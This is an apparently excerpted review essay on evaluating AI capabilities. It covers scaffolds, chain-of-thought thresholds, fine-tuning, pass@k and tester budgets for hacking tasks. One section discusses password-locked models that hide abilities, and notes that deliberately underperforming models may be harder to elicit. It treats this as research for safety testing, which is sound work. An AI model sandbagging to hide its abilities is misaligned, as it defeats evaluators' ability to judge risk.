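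A model's performance also depends on how people use it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a follow-up, the doctor and the model first assessed each case independently, and the model then combined their views. Doctors who worked this way scored 82–85%, compared with 75% for those with conventional resources.

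The model was the same in both trials, so the improvement came from how people worked with it. In the first trial, however, a test of GPT-4 alone would have overstated how much it helped the doctors. Someone judging a risk of misuse would need to know both how well the model does by itself and how well likely attackers work with it.

One objection is that if capability belongs to the whole system, comparisons between models lose their meaning. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) answers that testers can either compare models or describe a product, as long as they say which they are doing. It recommends holding the scaffold constant when comparing models, and when describing a product, treating the scaffold as part of it and reporting its tools, memory, prompts and permissions.

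Another objection is that good scaffolds take expertise, so most attackers would get little from a weak model. Riegler and colleagues accept this for the typical attacker, but reply that state-backed groups and organised criminals have the expertise, and that everyone else can use a scaffold once somebody publishes it. They don't claim that systems matter more than models. They never varied model size, so they can't say whether a larger model would have found the flaws without help. They also don't establish how often someone will exceed a provider's score by a dangerous margin.

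### Whether better scaffolds still add much

In online discussions of coding agents, sceptics argue that developers have already closed much of the elicitation gap. Developers now train models extensively by reinforcement learning on programming and other tasks with checkable answers. The sceptics say this training draws out abilities that once needed an elaborate scaffold, so even a polished commercial scaffold adds little on benchmarks where developers have already worked hard to raise scores. Some add that waiting a few months for a better model has helped more than engineering a better scaffold.

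A 2026 forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, takes the opposite view. It attributes much of the recent progress in practical use to two commercial scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and criticises METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, for leaving them out of its measurements.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two tools with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. It uses each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR repeatedly resampled the results to gauge the uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a very simple scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would produce, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four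 times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result.

This supports the sceptics on software tasks, although METR's adaptations of the two products were imperfect and the tests could have missed a moderate improvement. The tests also ran without human input, whereas people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it progresses.

Results from other kinds of work favour the elicitation view. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five recent models in three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffolds, at 28 percentage points, although Starace had predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for the strongest models. The gap for GPT-5.5 was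 only 6 points.

The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software fault spoiled. Counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. And Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so a scaffold with a planning stage may have helped more than it otherwise would.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs them in more than one scaffold. After they allowed for cost and differences between benchmarks, the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues equate this with roughly two years of progress, because prices for a given level of performance typically fall about tenfold a year.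 This directly challenges the claim that waiting for a better model brings larger gains than changing the scaffold.

All 18 models in the comparison were leading ones when they came out, and the choice of model might have mattered more if the sample had included much weaker ones. Most of the alternative scaffolds were specialised for a single benchmark and may not work as well elsewhere. On some benchmarks, changing the scaffold helped some models and hurt others. A lower price is not the same as a new ability, although an attacker on a fixed budget could use the savings to make many more attempts.

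The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest for programming, where developers have tried hardest to draw out what their models can do. It may extend to some cybersecurity tests, which require similar skills. It is much weaker for help with biological weapons, since developers train models to refuse such requests and have no commercial reason to perfect the answers.

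## The view that scale and elicitation cannot be separated

According to a third view, there is often no good answer to whether scale or elicitation was responsible for a gain, because the gain appears only when a large enough model is combined with a suitable method. In 2022, Google researchers had PaLM write out its reasoning before answering mathematical problems. The smallest version of the model did slightly worse than it had without this step, while the largest solved more than three times as many problems. This result fits both of the views described so far, since someone who compares the models will credit size and someone who compares the prompts will credit the method.

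### Methods that help only larger models

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the experiment on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems that take several steps. Both of their prompts contained solved examples, but only the chain-of-thought prompt included the reasoning. These are the percentages of problems that PaLM and LaMDA models solved:

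| Model | Parameters | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |

The small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and they often repeated themselves or never reached an answer. This is probably because the technique relies on skills that small models lack. To benefit from writing out its steps, a model has to understand the question, do the arithmetic, stay on topic and finish. If it is weak at any of these, an early mistake carries through to the end.

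Some other results fit this explanation. The researchers read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The model had misunderstood the problem in 20, left out a step in 18, and made other errors in 7. The 540-billion-parameter version corrected a substantial share of each kind. The content of the steps also mattered. When the researchers had large models write a row of dots before answering, which gave them extra computation but no reasoning, scores barely changed.

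The most direct evidence comes from supplying one of the missing skills, arithmetic. On MAWPS, an easier set of word problems, a 20-billion-parameter model called UL2 scored 16.6% with the standard prompt and 19.1% with chain of thought. When the researchers passed the equations in its reasoning to a calculator, the score rose to 42.7%. The calculator made almost no difference to the largest PaLM, which already scored 93.3%. On the harder GSM8K problems, the calculator raised UL2's score only from 4.4% to 6.9%, so the model must have lacked other skills those problems require.

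Instruction tuning showed a similar pattern a year earlier. It fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that the model will follow instructions for new tasks. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tried it on models of five sizes and tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. It clearly helped the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters. The largest, called FLAN, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw solved examples. But it made the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at the unfamiliar tasks.

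The researchers suggested that learning about 40 training tasks had used up the small models' capacity, leaving none for generalising. The small models could also have lacked the necessary skills, since an instruction doesn't help much if a model can't do anything resembling the task. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be right.

Tool use has a much lower threshold. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) applied their tool training to the 6.7-billion-parameter model discussed earlier and to four smaller models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. For most tools, the two smallest models did about equally well with and without them, and a benefit appeared at around 775 million parameters. The benefit was large in the 6.7-billion-parameter model, whose score on one set of word problems rose from 14.8% to 40.4% when the tools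 were switched on.

The exception was a Wikipedia search engine, which helped even the smaller models. Schick and colleagues think this is because it is comparatively easy to use. A search may need little more than a name copied from the question, whereas a calculator helps only if the model picks the right numbers and operation. This again suggests that a threshold depends on the skills a technique requires.

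### Why the thresholds move

The model size at which chain-of-thought prompting began to help varied with the model family and the task. Wei, Wang and colleagues concluded that it helps only models with around 100 billion parameters. But in their own results on GSM8K, it tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and added only 2.5 points to that of the slightly larger 68-billion-parameter LaMDA. It lowered the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K, but raised the same model's score from 55.1% to 75.2% on the task of judging whether sentences about sport were plausible.

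Further training can lower a threshold too. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* (2023), a survey, describes several projects that fine-tuned small models on written reasoning, sometimes produced by large models. The small models could then work step by step, which prompting alone had not achieved. However, they lost some of their general abilities in the process and still lagged behind large models on problems that required a lot of knowledge.

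Scale still matters in this last case, though less directly, because a large model had to write the reasoning before a small one could learn from it. But a tester can't assume that a technique will stay useless below a given number of parameters. A threshold found in one model family, on one task, with one kind of training, may not hold when any of these changes.

### Abilities that appear through prompting

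The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, illustrates emergent capabilities with the addition of large numbers. Models improved sharply at this task once users prompted them to work step by step, instead of improving gradually as they grew. In GPT-3, addition also improved suddenly with scale, but the report describes a jump caused by prompting. Under the usual definition of emergence, from Wei and colleagues, such a jump counts as emergent only if it occurs in larger models and not in smaller ones.

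Multi-step reasoning is similarly hard to classify. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists it among the abilities that appear suddenly with scale. In the PaLM experiment, however, increasing the model from 62 to 540 billion parameters added only about 8 points with the standard prompt, but 27 with the chain-of-thought prompt. An evaluator who used only the standard prompt would have seen a modest improvement and no sign of a jump.

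Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that many emergent abilities are really in-context learning, the capacity to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For example, given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model can infer the rule (add the numbers, then add one) and answer 12. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) summarises and builds on this general explanation.

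Lu and colleagues found that base models, which have been through pre-training but not post-training, can't solve the benchmark tasks in question unless the prompt includes examples. Instruction-tuned models can solve many of them from a description alone. In about 1,000 experiments, the tasks that instruction-tuned models solved without examples overlapped heavily with those that other models solved with examples. Lu and colleagues infer that both rely on in-context learning, and that instruction tuning lets models use it with only a description rather than giving them new abilities. In-context learning grows stronger with scale, and at some point it becomes strong enough for a particular task.

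If this view is right, an emergent ability of this kind always has two causes. Scale strengthens a general capacity, and prompting or instruction tuning gets the model to apply that capacity to a task. A model that is too small or lacks the right prompt fails at the task.

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tested the link further in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* by instruction-tuning 90 models, starting from base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Across a range of tasks, the tuned models' scores correlated significantly with the scores of their base versions when the base versions were given examples. This is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it may seem, because the correlation could also arise if some tasks are easier than others for any version of a model.

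An experiment by Elhady and colleagues, described in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, comes closer to testing cause and effect. When they continued training a model but abruptly switched to a new language, its in-context learning could collapse almost completely within 2,000 training steps. The model still learned the language but did not develop the abilities that should have followed. This suggests that at least some abilities depend on in-context learning.

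The explanation replaces many unpredictable abilities with a single capacity, but someone forecasting a dangerous ability would still need to know how strong that capacity must be for the task. The same survey points out that in-context learning need not improve abruptly, so the argument doesn't settle whether there will be a jump. Bonial and colleagues also limit their claims to text-only models, excluding agents and models with tools. Those excluded systems matter most in tests of hacking, for example, so the argument covers only part of what safety testers now examine.

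### Dividing a gain between the model and the methods

An invented example shows what can and can't be separated. An old model completes 5% of a set of hacking tasks with old methods. The developer then has a new model and some new methods, and tries every combination:

| | Old methods | New methods |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 5% | 12% |
| **New model** | 15% | 45% |

The success rate has risen by 40 points in all. Of these, 10 belong to the model, which brings them without any new method, and 7 belong to the methods, which bring them without a new model. The remaining 23 appear only when the new model and the new methods come together. In the notation used earlier, with m₁ and m₂ for the two models and e₁ and e₂ for the two sets of methods, the combined part is

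P(m₂, e₂) − P(m₂, e₁) − P(m₁, e₂) + P(m₁, e₁) = 45 − 15 − 12 + 5 = 23.

Statisticians call this an interaction. It can't be assigned to scale or elicitation alone, but the order of events can make it look as if it belongs to one of them. The success rate starts and ends at the same values in either order. If the new model comes first, the rate rises by 10 points at its launch and by another 30 when the methods arrive, and observers will blame an elicitation gap. If the methods come first, the rate rises by 7 points when they arrive and by another 33 when the model launches, and observers will blame scale.

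The same calculation works on real data from PaLM. The score rose 52 points from the 8-billion-parameter model with the standard prompt to the 540-billion-parameter model with chain of thought. The larger model alone adds 13 points, chain of thought alone subtracts 0.8, and combining them adds the remaining 39.8. If the 62-billion-parameter model is the old model, the rise is 47.3 points, with 8.3 from the larger model, 20.3 from chain of thought and 18.7 from combining them.

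An interaction measured in percentage points can be partly an artifact of the measure, as some sudden jumps are. The chain-of-thought prompt multiplied the 62-billion model's score by 3.1 and the 540-billion model's by 3.2, so there is hardly any interaction between these two models when improvements are measured as ratios. The larger model scores nearly twice as high as the smaller one with either prompt. But the prompt lowered the 8-billion model's score, so the interaction between that model and the larger ones remains in any units. Using ratios would also remove part of the interaction in the invented example, where multiplying the two separate improvements gives 36%, still short of 45%.

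On this benchmark, the claim that scale and elicitation cannot be separated holds well when one model is below a threshold and the other is above it. The claim is weaker when both models are above the threshold, because scale and elicitation each have a fairly steady, measurable effect there. Testers often will not know which case applies until they have tried the elicitation method on both models.

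### Why testers should retry methods that failed

Chain-of-thought prompting used more computation and lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, so a tester would have had good reason to drop it. Dropping it for the 540-billion-parameter version too would have understated that model's ability by 39 points. Testers therefore need to retry techniques on each new model, even if they were useless on the last one. They may also need to retry longer time limits, since Mythos 5 did much better than Claude Opus 5 at writing exploits only when both had six hours. A margin for error based on how much an old model gained from better methods could also be far too small for a new one.

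A technique can also fail because someone applied it badly. At the ordinary setting, Toolformer called a tool on only 8.5% of the questions in one test and scored 19.3%, compared with 18.9% without tools. Schick and colleagues then let it call a tool whenever the token that starts a call was among its ten most likely next tokens. It used tools on every question and scored 26.3%. The model had not changed, but someone who tried only the ordinary setting would have concluded that tools barely helped on this task.

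Skill at writing prompts matters in the same way. Wei, Wang and colleagues tried to write a chain-of-thought prompt for reversing a list of five items. Two of them failed, but a third wrote one that got the model to do the task perfectly. It makes sense to have more than one person try a technique before recording it as a failure.

The obvious objection is that this requires too much testing. The list of known techniques keeps growing, and testing each one separately isn't enough because one may help only alongside another, as the calculator did for UL2. Ten techniques that a tester can switch on or off give 1,024 combinations, and no team can run all of these on every model before a release date.

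Testers can still choose sensibly which techniques to retry on a new model. New prompts are quick to try, so they are worth retrying every time. For more demanding techniques, testers can read the old model's failed attempts to see what went wrong. If it understood the tasks but kept making arithmetic mistakes, and the new model is much better at arithmetic, the technique is worth another attempt. A small gain on the old model, such as the 2.5 points for the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA, may also be an early sign that the technique will work better on the new one. These are only rules of thumb, and Wei, Wang and colleagues warn that nobody could have predicted the success of chain of thought by extrapolating from small models.

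Testers should also keep running each test without chain-of-thought prompting. This kind of prompting lowered the largest GPT-3 model's score on one set of common-sense questions from 79.5% to 73.5%, so a team that used it on every test would have understated what the model could do.

### Why the distinction is still useful

People who accept all of this can still defend the distinction between scale and elicitation, because two causes can interact and yet call for different precautions. A fire needs both fuel and a spark, but storing fuel safely and banning smoking are separate jobs, often done by different people.

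A developer can test a newly trained model before anyone else has access to it, but many people can produce the cheap enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, at any time. A rule about training runs will not apply to those people, and a new model will still need thorough testing even if someone is watching for new enhancement methods.

The interaction fits this scheme if one asks whether the model or the methods changed last. In the invented example, suppose that the new methods were already public when the developer trained the new model. The developer could then have found the full 45% before release, including the 23 points, by testing more thoroughly and trying even methods that had done little for the old model. If the methods appeared a year after release, no such test could have found the 45%, and the developer would have needed either a margin for later improvements or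 a way to respond once the model was in use.

The elicitation gap also remains well defined for any single model, even though its size would be different for a larger or smaller one.

The defence is least convincing when a company launches a new model and a new scaffold together, because neither change came last. The company can usually work out what happened by running the old model in the new scaffold and the new model in the old one. Outsiders may not have access to both models and both scaffolds, and without those results they can see only that the score went from 5% to 45%.

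## Whether later fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates it

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so an ability that appears afterwards may be new or may already have been there. Much of the debate is about reasoning training, in which developers use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems to get models to work through a problem at length before answering.

If reasoning training creates abilities, its surprises resemble those of a new and larger training run. The earlier evaluation was right about the old version, and the developer needs to test the new one. If the training reveals abilities, the earlier evaluation missed something the model could already do, and other people may find a cheaper way to elicit it. As *Bits That Count* (2026) explains, a model that needs only the right prompt to do something dangerous poses a very different risk from one that lacks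 the ability.

Three signs suggest that a model already had an ability before fine-tuning: a few examples are enough to bring it out, the fine-tuning takes little computing power, or the original model sometimes succeeds when given many attempts. Each sign can mislead, and they can support opposite conclusions about the same model.

This question is hard to answer partly because it is unclear what counts as having an ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) proposes that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform well, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate like a professional, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt. Fine-tuning raises the same problem because the examples may show a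 model how to use knowledge it already has or may supply knowledge it lacks.

### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

Few natural cases of hidden abilities are known, so Greenblatt and colleagues made artificial ones. They trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write code as badly as a 1-billion-parameter one. They then tried to restore the full ability without the password.

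Fine-tuning on good answers usually restored the lost performance. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of it, while a multiple-choice exam took a few hundred. Examples from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others. Some abilities came back even when the examples covered only a subject locked with a different password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Answers written by a weaker model improved the locked models but often left them well short of their full ability, however many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens tests like those in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude.

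Reinforcement learning with no examples, only a signal of whether each answer was right, recovered most of the programming ability. The method did worse in mathematics, because the model that the locked model was imitating was so bad at the problems that the locked model hardly ever produced a right answer to reward.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods in *The Elicitation Game*. Besides password-locked models, they built models whose hidden ability was harder to recover, using circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the internal processing behind chosen outputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. *The Elicitation Game* recommends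 that testers fine-tune whenever they can.

These results show that fine-tuning is good at recovering an ability that someone has hidden, but not that an ability must have been there whenever a few examples bring it out. An artificially hidden ability may also be easier to recover than a natural one. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their models to do the tasks well, which may have kept the ability easy to recover after they locked the models, and the lock may have been a simple rule. When they trained small models to hide an ability from the start, recovering it took two to four times as much data. Recovering an ability from a model that underperformed deliberately might be even harder.

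### A thousand examples and seven chip-hours

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Before the fine-tuning, it solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for high-school students. They trained it on 1,000 questions with written reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the model then solved 15 of the problems.

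They raised the score from 15 to 17 out of 30 problems without further training, by blocking the end marker and adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking. They presented this as a way of turning extra computing power into better answers, but Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that most of the link between computing power and score came from cutting the model's reasoning short, which lowered its score. A gain of two problems out of 30 is also too small to prove much.

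Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the same model on 817 examples, and its average score on the same contest rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. (The two groups measured different starting scores, probably because Muennighoff and colleagues took a single most likely answer to each problem and Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 samples.) Ye and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned the mathematics in pre-training and that the examples taught it how to apply it.

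Their best evidence is a comparison with Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size and design whose pre-training data were weaker in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning on the same 817 examples, Qwen1.5 scored only 10.0%. If the examples had been enough to create the ability, the older model should have gained it too. But a student who knows more mathematics also learns new mathematics faster, so the comparison shows that the newer model was better prepared, but not that it could already do everything it did after fine-tuning.

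An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions in the s1 training data correct. A model that improves this much from solutions that are so often wrong is probably learning habits such as working for longer and checking its steps, more than mathematical facts.

However, both sets of examples relied on stronger models. The s1 solutions came from Gemini, and many of the candidate solutions for LIMO came from DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model at the time. The s1 questions were ones the starting model had got wrong. Some skill may therefore have passed from the stronger models to the weaker ones, a process called distillation.

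The seven chip-hours don't settle the matter either, because they leave out the computing power Google had used on the model that wrote the solutions. Someone worried about misuse most needs to know that the gain takes little computing power to obtain, but that is weak evidence about where the ability came from.

### Success among many attempts

A more direct check is to give the original model many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives a pass@100 of about 87%.

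If fine-tuning raises the success rate on a problem from 2% to 40%, the model succeeds 20 times as often with one attempt. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises only from 87% to nearly 100%. If the original model had no chance of solving the problem, its score would stay at zero however many attempts it got. Comparing the two versions over many attempts can therefore help distinguish problems that fine-tuning made easier from those it made possible.

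Researchers usually estimate pass@k by taking n samples for each problem, with n at least k, and counting the c correct ones. The estimate for each problem is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then average these estimates over all the problems in the test.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. This table shows the percentage of 821 competition problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved as its training went on:

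| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. For example, a model might solve each of two test problems 10% of the time before training, then always solve the first and never the second afterward. Its score with one attempt would rise from 10% to 50%, but its score with 100 attempts, where one success is enough, would fall from nearly 100% to 50%.

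Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model could solve before and after training. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once before training and 19 afterwards, all of them among the original 23. In the part of a programming benchmark that they listed, another model solved 23 problems before training and 20 afterwards, only one of which was new. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce.

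Guessing is a serious problem with this method. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning and found the same pattern. They also read solutions to 25 hard questions from an easier set of word problems. The original model had answered each question correctly at least once, and they found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The programming results are more convincing because a guessed program will almost never pass all of its tests.

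Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions by DeepSeek R1 outperformed its original version however many attempts each was given, which suggests that it had learned to solve problems the original could not. The s1 and LIMO models also learned from stronger models, though from far fewer examples. Their fine-tuning may therefore have created part of the ability, even though the small number of examples suggests that it revealed an existing one.

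Muennighoff and colleagues gave their starting model up to 64 attempts per question and took a majority vote, and it still scored below s1. This doesn't show that the ability was missing, because a majority vote fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If only five of the 64 attempts were right, the vote would usually pick a wrong answer.

### Whether reinforcement learning can extend a model's reach

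Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, offer an explanation for the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training then pushes the model towards attempts that did better than the group's average and away from those that did worse. For attempt i, the size of the push depends on

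(rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, then rᵢ and r̄ are both zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Yue and colleagues used groups of eight attempts. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, about 15% of these groups contain at least one success, so training can make progress on it. At a success rate of 0.01%, fewer than one group in a thousand contains a success. When Yue and colleagues enlarged the groups to 32, the trained model did slightly better at large k but still fell behind the original model, which fits this explanation.

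Cai and colleagues therefore helped the model with problems at the edge of its ability. In each of three rounds, they made 256 attempts at every problem and picked 20 that the model solved rarely or not at all. They fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to those 20, then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised the success rate with 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the original models. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points on average.

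Cai and colleagues confirm the earlier result for ordinary reinforcement learning and show a way around it. Their method isn't a clean counterexample, since the solutions came from a stronger model. The newly solved problems also may not have been impossible before. A problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts will go unsolved in 256 attempts about 77% of the time, and Cai and colleagues chose unsolved problems close to the limit.

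They also cite earlier replies to Yue and colleagues. Some argue that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning if the measure counts the reasoning as well as the final answer. Others report that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. This is plausible because training that makes a model reliable on moderately hard problems may also let it occasionally solve harder ones that it never solved before, and further training can then reward those successes.

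Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their result, and suggested that models might discover new strategies if they could act repeatedly in an environment and learn from its responses. Their results therefore apply best to short training runs on small models that answer in a single turn. They are weak evidence about the reasoning training that leading companies now do, which is much larger and includes long tasks with tools.

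### Measuring how much a model has to learn

The number of examples is a crude measure because some examples contain far more information than others. The answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits, while a worked solution may run to thousands of words. This may be why the locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of multiple-choice answers but sometimes only one program.

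Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, limited how much a model could learn by letting only some of its parameters change. Fine-tuning as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and fine-tuning thousands or tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits per parameter, 100 parameters can store no more than about 200 letters of plain text. That is far too little to hold a new subject, so most of what produced the improvement must already have been in the model.

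A related measure is excess description length, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) introduces on the grounds that accuracy, loss curves and the number of examples don't cleanly separate revealing from teaching. Before the model trains on each example, the researcher records how much probability pᵢ it gave to the correct answer. After training, the researcher records the probability qᵢ that the finished model gives to the same answer. The measure is

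Σ log₂(1/pᵢ) − Σ log₂(1/qᵢ),

which is the number of bits the model absorbed from the examples. Suppose a model starts by guessing among four options. If one example is enough to make it confidently right about all the rest, it has absorbed about 2 bits. If it goes on guessing for 500 examples before it learns the subject, it has absorbed about 1,000.

*Bits That Count* applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Models that already had the relevant knowledge needed orders of magnitude less information to reach similar performance than models that had to learn it. The paper includes controlled experiments that varied what the model knew beforehand, which makes it better evidence than a count of examples.

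These methods are the most promising way to classify an ability that someone has already brought out. They can't rule out an ability that nobody has found, because the tester first needs training examples that produce it. A model that already has half the knowledge a task requires will absorb an intermediate amount of information, and researchers have not agreed on how many bits separate revealing an ability from creating it.

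### Cases that remain unclassifiable

Of the experiments described here, fine-tuning on a few solutions from a stronger model is the hardest to classify. Cai and colleagues used only 20 such solutions in each round, which suggests that fine-tuning revealed an existing ability. But the original model had failed to solve some of the problems in 256 attempts, so fine-tuning may have created a new ability. Both may be partly true if pre-training supplied most of the knowledge and the stronger model supplied a missing strategy.

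Long tasks, such as the ten-step break-in discussed earlier, pose a different problem. If a model has a 10% chance of completing each step, its chance of completing all ten is one in ten billion. Training that raises the success rate on each step to 80% raises the overall chance to about 11%. The original model could sometimes complete each step, but no tester could have run enough attempts to see it finish the task. One could say that the training revealed the model's ability to do each step, or that it created the ability to do the whole task.

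Pass@k also requires an easy way to recognise success. A computer can check a mathematical answer or run a program, but experts would have to read all 256 plans for a laboratory procedure, and perhaps try some, to judge them. Testers can't easily find out whether a model occasionally produces a good plan, so they may be unable to tell whether later fine-tuning created that ability or made good plans more frequent.

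Outsiders can't make most of these comparisons for a closed model, because doing so requires access to the version from before the training. METR has measured how much OpenAI's post-training improved GPT-4, but a difference in scores doesn't show how much of the improvement the earlier version was already capable of.

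## How much competent testers still miss

In March 2024 METR published an experiment on how much more performance a skilled team could get from a model that its developer had already finished. METR tested several versions of GPT-4, from the raw pre-trained model to the June 2023 update, on 195 tasks. The tasks included building a small web service, repairing a faulty server and answering questions that required a web search.

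In a simple scaffold, the raw model completed 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version completed 30%. OpenAI's post-training had thus added about 25 percentage points, roughly the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR then spent considerable effort improving the scaffold, adding tools for browsing and editing files. In the last version, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a copy fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings chose one. Success rose from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

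The 8 points are the better guide to what competent testers miss, because few of them would judge a model by its raw version. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has fine-tuned it well to act on its own. More scaffolding didn't always help, and two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

METR said its estimates might be too high because it had picked tasks that it expected to be neither too easy nor too hard for these agents, which tends to exaggerate the differences between them. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which might have done better with more careful prompting. But the estimates might also be too low. The tasks did not test dangerous abilities, which developers may have left with more room for improvement because they have no commercial reason to polish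 them. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, without access to the weights, and it left out some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations.

Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, and success rates had levelled off by that point. A larger budget would probably have changed little for the 2023 models.

### Budgets a hundred times larger

By 2026, the token budget had become one of the easiest things for a tester to get wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular reported this change that March in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt at its hacking tasks, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. The record of such a long attempt doesn't fit into a model's context window, the text it can take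 in at once, so the scaffolds used compaction, which replaces the older parts of the record with a summary.

AISI then used the number of tokens each successful attempt had taken to calculate what share of attempts would have succeeded under each smaller limit. The success rate was still rising at high budgets, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less. AISI says that until about November 2025, larger budgets mostly just increased costs, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes.

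AISI's suite of hacking tasks has about 70 items, so the 8% represents only about six of them, and AISI warns that its curves could shift with larger samples. AISI also can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold, although newer models made better use of the same type of scaffold.

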